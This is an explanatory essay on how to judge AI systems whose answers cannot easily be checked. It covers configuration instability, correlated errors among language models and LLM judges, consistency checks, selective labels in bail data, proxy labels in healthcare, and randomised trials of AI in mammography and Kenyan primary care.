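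The hospital has too few urgent scans to tell whether the tool is better than the doctors. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in the doctors' favour to 7 points in the tool's favour, so the tool could be much better, and the p-value of 0.24 doesn't mean that the two are equally good. With 600 urgent scans in the same proportions, the discordant pairs would be 18 and 36 and the p-value would fall to about 0.02, but the hospital would need three years to collect that many scans.

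The test also requires the results for each scan, which suppliers seldom publish. Suppose the hospital knew only that the tool had missed 10 and the doctors 16. If all 10 of the tool's misses were among the doctors' 16, the discordant pairs would be 0 and 6, with a p-value of about 0.03. If none were, the discordant pairs would be 10 and 16, with a p-value of about 0.33. The same totals could therefore give a statistically significant difference or not, at the usual threshold of 0.05.

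Someone also has to decide which 200 scans were urgent. If the hospital used the doctors' own labels as the reference, every urgent scan they missed would count as routine, and their miss rate would be zero by definition. An independent panel or the patients' later diagnoses would be a fairer reference, though the hospital may never learn the outcome for many patients.

These miss rates also leave out false alarms. A tool that marked every scan urgent would miss nothing, but it would be useless. Suppose the tool wrongly marks 5% of the 19,800 non-urgent scans as urgent (990 scans), and the doctors wrongly mark 2% (396 scans). The tool then catches 6 more urgent scans than the doctors but moves 594 more non-urgent scans to the front of the queue, where they delay urgent patients. The tool may be no better than the doctors at telling urgent scans from routine ones, and may just mark more scans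 as urgent.

Many tools give each scan a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a scan counts as urgent. The hospital can therefore raise the threshold until the tool, like the doctors, wrongly marks 2% of the non-urgent scans as urgent, and then compare how many urgent scans each missed. If the tool now misses 18, it has done slightly worse than the doctors, who missed 16. The hospital should set the threshold using other scans, because choosing it on the 200 in the comparison would give the tool an advantage the doctors did not have.

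## Does agreement between answers show that they are right?

Answers can match because they are all right or because they all contain the same mistake. A hospital can count the urgent scans its AI tool missed only after someone has established which scans were urgent. Often nobody has, so people run the system again, change its settings or give the same case to another system, and are reassured if the answers match.

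Stability is how consistently a system gives the same output for the same case across repeated runs and reasonable settings. Low stability is a sign of error, since a tool that marks the same scan urgent in one run and routine in another is wrong in one of them. High stability is much weaker evidence that the outputs are right, because a tool that marks every scan routine is perfectly stable but misses every urgent one.

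### One model in eight configurations

Public bodies increasingly use AI to sort documents, and whoever sets up such a system has to make many small choices. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much these choices matter by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that British MPs asked the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already given each question a topic, which served as the reference.

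She compared eight configurations. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a rule for choosing between them and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, mentioned the historical period or let the model answer in free text. An organisation could reasonably have chosen any of them.

The configurations matched the human coding on between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Judged by accuracy alone, they were interchangeable. Yet 291 of the 1,199 questions with a complete set of labels (24.3%) received different labels from different configurations. Her counts divide the questions as follows:

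| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions |
|---|---|
| All the same, and matching the human coding | 717 |
| All the same, but different from the human coding | 191 |
| Different, with some matching the human coding | 215 |
| Different, with none matching the human coding | 76 |

Agreement was still informative. The default configuration matched the human coding on 79.0% of the unanimous questions and, by these counts, on only about 40% of the others. A department could therefore sensibly send the 291 questions on which the configurations disagreed to a person. But that person would not see the 191 questions on which all eight configurations gave the same answer and it differed from the human coding.

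The same filter can make a system look better than it is. A supplier that scored only the unanimous questions could report an accuracy of 79.0% instead of 69.6% without changing any labels. The filter also removes half of the questions about public lands, so the higher score applies to an easier set of questions with a different mix of topics.

Unstable labels are good enough for some uses. Someone who wanted to know what MPs asked about most would get the same top five topics from every configuration. But the order varied, and three of the eight configurations ranked international affairs above government operations.

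The effect of sending uncertain outputs to a human reviewer can also vary widely between configurations. Yorke tried a rule that flagged any output for which the model's probability for a topic, read at one point in its answer, was below 0.99. Under the default configuration, this flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest matched the human coding 83.6% of the time. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were barely more accurate than the full set. Across all eight configurations, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. A threshold chosen for one configuration can therefore fail in another. This doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the software may have read the probability before the model had settled on its final label.

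The human codes are also judgments. One question from March 2006 sought help for victims of domestic violence and mentioned a refuge that was short of money. The human coders and five configurations labelled it "law and crime", while three configurations labelled it "social welfare". Both labels are sensible, so some of the 191 unanimous "errors" may be reasonable readings or mistakes by the coders.

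The study also covers only one task and one model. Yorke ran 17 configurations but lost part of the data for nine of them. She then reran the default configuration five times without changes, and pairs of these runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels. The other configurations disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, which suggests that settings matter more than chance. But she did the reruns about five months later, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The 24.3% figure therefore doesn't show how unstable other systems are, though it does show that configurations with similar accuracy can disagree on many answers.

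### Equal accuracy, different treatment

Researchers call this problem predictive multiplicity. Yorke cites 2020 work by Marx and colleagues, which showed that classifiers with similar overall performance can make conflicting predictions about the same individuals. For example, a bank might be choosing between two credit models that are each right about 900 of the same 1,000 applicants. If their errors don't overlap, the models disagree about 200 people. The bank has no reason to prefer either model on accuracy, but its choice determines which of those 200 people it accepts. Those it refuses could fairly object that an equally accurate model would have accepted them.

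Yorke also examined 37 policy documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they require organisations to look for such conflicts. Both sets expect organisations to test AI and have people oversee it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It also requires them to ensure consistent performance, but that provision does not specify a measure of agreement between repeated runs. A guide for public auditors, which the UK's National Audit Office helped write, recommends running the same prompt several times. A British testing framework recommends looking for inconsistent answers to similar prompts. Its example of a pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable.

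The British documents mostly expect public bodies to check their own use of AI, while the EU gives much of the testing to AI providers. Neither approach consistently requires anyone to report how many individual answers change between configurations, or which errors the configurations share. The passages Yorke cites don't specifically address dropping disputed cases before calculating accuracy. She wants organisations to report changed answers, shared errors and dropped cases when important work depends on the outputs. Her analysis covers written requirements, so it can't show how organisations test their systems in practice.

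### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Yorke used a temperature of zero for her five reruns, but 65 of the 1,200 questions still changed label at least once.

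*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how rounding can lead a model to give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which its chips add numbers. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks and therefore what it writes next.

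Engineers can prevent this by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines used this method to get identical outputs in 1,000 runs, although it made the system considerably slower. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a way to limit the slowdown to requests that need identical outputs, such as evaluations and safety audits.

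Reproducible outputs would help with appeals and audits. If a benefits system refused a claim, an auditor could rerun the case and get the output the caseworker saw, as long as the agency had kept the same model, software and input. Evaluators could also rule out server load as the cause of a change in a model's score. But a reproducible system repeats its mistakes, and a slight rewording of the question may still change its answer.

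Reproducibility can even hide uncertainty. Suppose a model assessing a claim gives "approve" a probability of 51% and "refuse" 49%. At a temperature of zero, a reproducible system approves the claim every time, and a caseworker who sees only the answer can't tell how close the decision was.

### Asking the same model again

Repeated runs can show whether a system's failures are predictable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an AI agent that always fails on the same tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. Both can have the same accuracy, but an operator can give the difficult tasks to someone else only if the failures are predictable. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and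 the ability to predict failure improved only slightly.

Some developers run a model several times and take the majority answer. If a model has a 70% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, and each run is independent, a majority of five runs will be right about 84% of the time. But if the model gets the same 70 out of 100 questions right on every run and the other 30 wrong, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a question that the model answers correctly in only 40% of runs, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

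Voting removes random errors but not systematic ones. Someone who sees five identical answers can conclude that the model answers that question consistently, but can't tell whether the answer is right.

### What a second system adds

A different system may not make the same systematic errors, so its agreement can be better evidence. How much better depends on how often both systems are wrong on the same question. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 5% of a set of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of the questions (5% of 5%). If the second system shares half of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

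| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
| One right, one wrong | 950 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 250 |

If the systems' errors are independent, an answer they agree on has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong (25 of 9,050). If half of the errors are shared, the chance is about 2.6% (250 of 9,500). Systems that share errors therefore agree more often, but the answers they agree on are more likely to be wrong. A high rate of agreement between two systems is not a reason to trust either of them unless someone has measured how often they are wrong together.

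Even very different readers can make the same errors. The invented tool and the hospital's doctors both missed the same 4 urgent scans. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed an average of 0.8 of the same scans.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers hoped that if separate teams each wrote their own version of a program, the versions would fail independently. In this method, N-version programming, several versions run on the same input and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports a test of whether such programs do fail independently.

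Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Every program first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

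Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. A competent person working alone can easily make these mistakes, so separating the programmers did not prevent them.

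The programs were short and all addressed one problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply to other software. Advocates of the method criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that the method may give less protection than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

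A second program can still serve as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's flap and slat control system, which ran two programs and disconnected if their results differed by too much. It could do this because the crew could land safely without it. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Both systems could respond safely to disagreement without determining which program was right. The invented hospital could have a radiologist immediately read any scan on which two tools disagreed, though this would not catch the scans that both tools missed.

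AI has made N-version programming easy enough to try again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to write many versions of the same program. If one model writes all the versions, we have even less reason to expect independent mistakes than when 27 students wrote them.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

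People who use one language model to check another often choose a model from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes the models' errors independent in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both answered wrongly.

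On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Buying models from two leading companies may therefore give less protection against errors than it seems to.

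Random choice is a low baseline. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so two people who had never met would also choose the same wrong option more often than chance. Some shared "errors" may also be right answers where the answer key is mistaken. Neither point makes agreement between models safer to rely on, because a user who sees two models agree can't remove the tempting options.

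Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. In simplified form, it is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

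Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this pattern. The pattern worries the researchers because, as mistakes become harder for humans to spot, people may rely more on AI checkers that are also more likely to share those mistakes. Both studies tested older models on multiple-choice questions, so they can't establish how much today's systems share errors in open-ended work.

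Shared errors distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers in place of an answer key. A model used this way marks a wrong answer as right if it gave the same wrong answer itself, so it overstates the accuracy of weaker models. It also understates the accuracy of stronger models, because it marks them wrong on questions that they answered correctly and it did not.

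Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine judge models graded written answers from 39 models. The more a model resembled a judge, the higher the judge tended to score it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model had answered only 41% of the multiple-choice versions correctly and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers, which people had hoped not to need.

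Shared judgments matter even when nobody is using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of its applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom the models wrongly rated low would have had little chance of an interview at another firm.

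### What contradictions prove

Comparing a system's answers to related questions can prove that it has made a mistake, even if nobody knows any of the right answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method, in which a tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the system's answers are related in that way.

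One of their examples is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. Suppose a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. A tester could therefore have known before the first match that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong. The check doesn't show which one was wrong, or whether both were.

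Fluri and colleagues applied four checks of this kind to GPT-4's forecasts, with the share of serious violations given here in brackets. The probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should add up to 100% (10.9%). Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer (12.5%). Forecasts of the 100 metres world record shouldn't get slower over the years (16.0%). Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A (58.8%). Randomness explained less than a fifth of the serious violations in the rewording check.

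Even systems far better than people can fail consistency checks. The chess program Leela Chess Zero sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image. In one position, it rated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then rated the chance at 0% after Black made that move. These failures were rare, and random testing would find few of them. A search designed to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many.

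The same approach can test decisions that have no agreed right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. People can disagree about who should get bail and still agree that this pattern makes no sense. A caseworker could test a benefits system by raising a claimant's income and checking that a refusal doesn't turn into an approval.

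GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo are old, but wording still causes problems. In 2026, researchers at Princeton University found that AI agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service not responding, but could fail when the same instruction was phrased differently.

Developers can make a model do better on one consistency check without making it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious violations of the check on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations of the rewording check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

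A model could pass every check and still be wrong, whereas a formal proof establishes that its conclusion is true. One forecaster might have given Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 90% chance of getting through the group stage, while another gave 2% and 30%. Both pairs of forecasts pass the consistency check, because neither makes winning more likely than getting through the group stage. But they can't both be right, and we can't use the check to choose between them.

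## How can a decision be judged when the right answer is unknown?

Anyone can tell which football forecaster is better after enough matches, because every match has a recorded result. High-impact decisions often leave no such record. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan. A woman whose mammogram looked normal may discover two years later that she has cancer. A health system looking for its sickest patients may have good records only of how much each one cost. In all these cases, a system can make errors that never show up in its measured accuracy.

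### Errors that nobody follows up

Suppose the invented hospital follows up only the scans that its tool marks as urgent. It confirms that 190 of them were urgent, but never finds out about the 10 urgent scans that the tool marked as routine.

| | True figures | Hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent scans | 200 | 190 |
| Caught by the tool | 190 | 190 |
| Missed by the tool | 10 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (share of urgent scans caught) | 95% | 100% |

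This is follow-up bias, and it hides any number of misses. With 50 misses a year instead of 10, the hospital would record 150 urgent scans, all caught, and still calculate a sensitivity of 100%. The only clue would be an apparent drop in urgent cases.

The hospital could have radiologists carefully reread a random sample of the routine pile, but misses are hard to find this way because they are rare. If the tool also raises 990 false alarms, the routine pile holds 18,820 scans. A sample of 1,000 has about a 58% chance of containing none of the 10 misses. Radiologists would have to reread about 4,900 scans, a quarter of the pile, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. Checking later hospital records for patients who came back with a bleed would take less work, although some will have gone to another hospital or died at home.

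The hospital can choose to follow up more patients, but in other settings the decision itself makes the outcome impossible to observe. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can see whether he would have come to court if released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes the same difficulty in lending, where only people who receive a loan can default on it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. An algorithm can look accurate on the people whom past decision-makers accepted and still be badly wrong about those they refused.

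### What lenient judges reveal

The best-known attempt to get around selective labels is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which examined bail decisions in New York City using data on 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on defendants who were not in the training data.

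Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 736, of whom about 112 (15.2%) missed a court date. They detained the other 264, so nobody could observe whether those defendants would have appeared in court. If the judges had released everyone, the number missing court could have been anywhere from 112 to 376. This range is too wide to establish whether an algorithm would choose better than the judges.

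Some of the judges' choices looked like mistakes even without the missing outcomes. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. But the judges might have known the risk and thought it didn't justify jail. Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones to distinguish poor predictions from a high threshold for detention.

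In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges sitting in the same courthouse on the same weekday of the same month see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If each group heard 1,000 cases, the lenient judges would release 829 people, and the researchers would know whether each of them came to court. The algorithm would then pick the 66 riskiest of the 829 for detention, leaving 763, the same number that the stricter judges would release. The researchers can compare the two groups of 763 without guessing how any jailed defendant would have behaved, because the lenient judges had released everyone in the algorithm's group.

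By detaining more people, the stricter judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the lenient ones. With the same number of extra detentions, the algorithm would have reduced missed court dates by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. The judges did worse because they chose their extra detentions from across the whole range of risk. The algorithm would have chosen only from the riskiest 12% of defendants, a group that made up about a third of the judges' extra detentions.

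### Factors that only the judge sees

The most widely quoted results of the bail study depend on stronger assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the algorithm made every decision, the city could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more missed dates. Both estimates involve releasing some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to assume that these people would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records.

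Using the behaviour of released defendants to predict how detained ones would have behaved goes wrong if judges make good use of information that isn't in the records. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, know that they signal a high risk, and detain every young defendant who has one. None of the young people they release will have these tattoos, and their good behaviour will make the detained defendants look safe to release too. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) gives the example of demeanour, since a defendant who seems responsible may be both more likely to be released and more likely to return to court.

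Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested a worst case, assuming that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court if released. The reduction in missed court dates was still 58% as large as in the main estimate, mainly because most of it came from detaining risky people whom the judges had released and whose outcomes are known. The researchers also trained an algorithm to imitate the judges using only the recorded facts. Releasing defendants in the order this algorithm suggested worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. Other factors the judges responded to in the courtroom seem, on balance, to have made their decisions worse.

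Comparing lenient and strict judges also requires assuming that, among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges are as risky on average as those released by strict ones. This assumption would fail if the lenient judges were unusually good at telling which defendants were risky. Kleinberg and colleagues checked it by using the lenient judges' cases to predict outcomes in the stricter judges' cases, and the predictions fitted well. This supports the assumption, but the check can only use defendants whom a judge released.

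Later statistical work shows how much such comparisons depend on their assumptions. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), if the judge sees more than the algorithm, the data may give only a range for the algorithm's performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming that released and detained defendants with the same records would have behaved alike, and that defendants of every recorded type have some chance of release and some chance of detention. If a bank has never lent to anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the second assumption fails for those applicants, however many other loans the bank has made.

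Even a correct estimate for missed court dates would not settle whether the algorithm makes better decisions, because judges might also care about violence or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues examined both and found that the algorithm could do better than judges on missed court dates without doing worse on either. They warn against applying the method to sentencing, because it depends on many factors that the data don't measure, not only on risk. Their figures also hold only if judges follow the algorithm, and no simulation can establish that they would.

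### When the label stands for something else

Sometimes every case has a recorded outcome, but that outcome is only a proxy label, a measurement that stands in for what people want to know.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. It did not use race as an input, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it gave Black patients lower scores. Black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same score.

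The algorithm could have caused this even if it predicted costs very well. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One can easily take time off for appointments and has bills of $9,000 a year, while the other can't and has bills of $4,000. A perfect prediction of costs would put the first patient far ahead of the second. Obermeyer's team found the problem by comparing the scores with separate measures of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions each patient had. Testing the predictions against actual costs could not have revealed it, because the two would match.

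Criminal justice records don't show exactly who has offended. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* trained its models on convictions rather than arrests, because police can arrest an innocent person and a model trained on arrests would learn to treat him as a reoffender. A conviction is much better evidence that someone committed a crime, but convictions leave out crimes that nobody detected or that the prosecution couldn't prove. The researchers accept this omission and regard convictions as less biased. They are probably right about wrongful arrests, but convictions still depend on where the police look. If officers patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another, its residents will have more convictions for the same behaviour.

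The invented hospital would face a similar choice if it had to define "urgent" from old records. It might count a scan as urgent if the patient had emergency surgery within a day. That would leave out patients who were too frail for an operation, and the tool might learn to put them at the back of the queue. Before using such a label, the hospital would have to compare it with a more direct measure of urgency, such as specialists' full review of a few hundred cases.

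### Outcomes that arrive years later

Doctors usually find the cancers that breast screening misses, but it takes time. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Because these cancers tend to be more aggressive, their number is one of the main measures of how well screening works. Counting them takes about two years, and by then the AI software may have changed.

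Even then, an interval cancer doesn't prove that anybody made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in a Swiss programme. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in only 37. The other 82 mammograms looked normal even in hindsight, perhaps because the tumour had not yet grown or could not be seen. Counting all 119 as misses would be too harsh on the original readers, but counting only the 37 would depend on the judgment of reviewers who knew the outcome.

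If two large groups of women are alike except that only one has AI-supported screening, a difference in their rates of interval cancer is evidence about the AI, even when nobody can say which individual readings were wrong.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a decision made with AI or one made in the usual way. The groups then tend to be alike in every respect, including those that nobody recorded, so researchers do not need the assumptions about tattoos or demeanour that the bail study needed. A trial also tests the decision itself, which can differ from the AI's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, so a test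 of the model alone would have suggested a large benefit.

MASAI, the largest trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening found in each group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

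| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

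Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence that the hospitals could do much less reading without finding fewer cancers.

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, but the difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) both reported the 12% reduction, which made the result sound stronger than it was. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. That margin was 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside it.

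The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Two random groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more known cases. Some of the gap may be chance. Some is probably cancers that AI-supported screening found early, while similar ones in the standard group were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. These undiagnosed cancers are missing from the standard group's 355, so its true sensitivity was lower than 73.8%.

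The increase in detected cancers could also reflect overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Results reported by Hernström and colleagues suggest that overdiagnosis doesn't explain the whole increase, since AI-supported screening found 53 more invasive cancers and no more of the lowest-grade early ones. But as Sánchez points out, no analysis of MASAI measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

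### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Another trial, which tested a language model, had much less encouraging results. The Kenyan company Penda Health runs primary care clinics where clinical officers, who are not physicians, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes in the background and point out possible errors, according to Michigan Public (2026). In an earlier study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician surveyed who had used it said it had improved the care they gave.

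The trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then measured what happened to patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result establishes a benefit. Even a trial depends on finding out what happened to patients, and these totals leave out 344 of those enrolled, more than the 196 whose treatment failed.

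The tool reduced errors without clearly helping patients. One reason may be that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so failures are rare and a modest benefit is hard to detect. Another is that an error in a patient's notes is itself a proxy label. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved notes and recommendations, but better notes don't always mean better health.

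The tool may also have done some harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from a similar system in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. They judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 encounters (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. Benefits and harms on this scale could largely cancel out, although the review didn't measure patient outcomes.

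This is also why success stories are weak evidence. One clinical officer told Michigan Public that she would have sent a sick child home if the tool had not prompted her to look again. Cases like that are memorable, and the clinician knows that the tool helped. But if she follows bad advice and the patient goes elsewhere when he gets worse, she may never find out that the advice was bad.

### What a trial leaves open

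A trial tests a particular version of a system in particular clinics on a limited number of people. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that MASAI took place in one country with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. A clinic with older machines or less experienced readers can't assume the same benefit. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites in Britain, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a case had to change, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Even at a hospital that took part in the trial, patients and equipment can change after the system is released.

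MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared it with version 2.1 on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so it was no better at identifying cancers that screening had missed. This quick comparison is useful but can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The Kenyan result has the same limit, since a newer language model might give better advice than GPT-4o but clinicians might still ignore it. If developers release a new version every few months and each trial takes years, hospitals will nearly always be using a version that no trial has tested.

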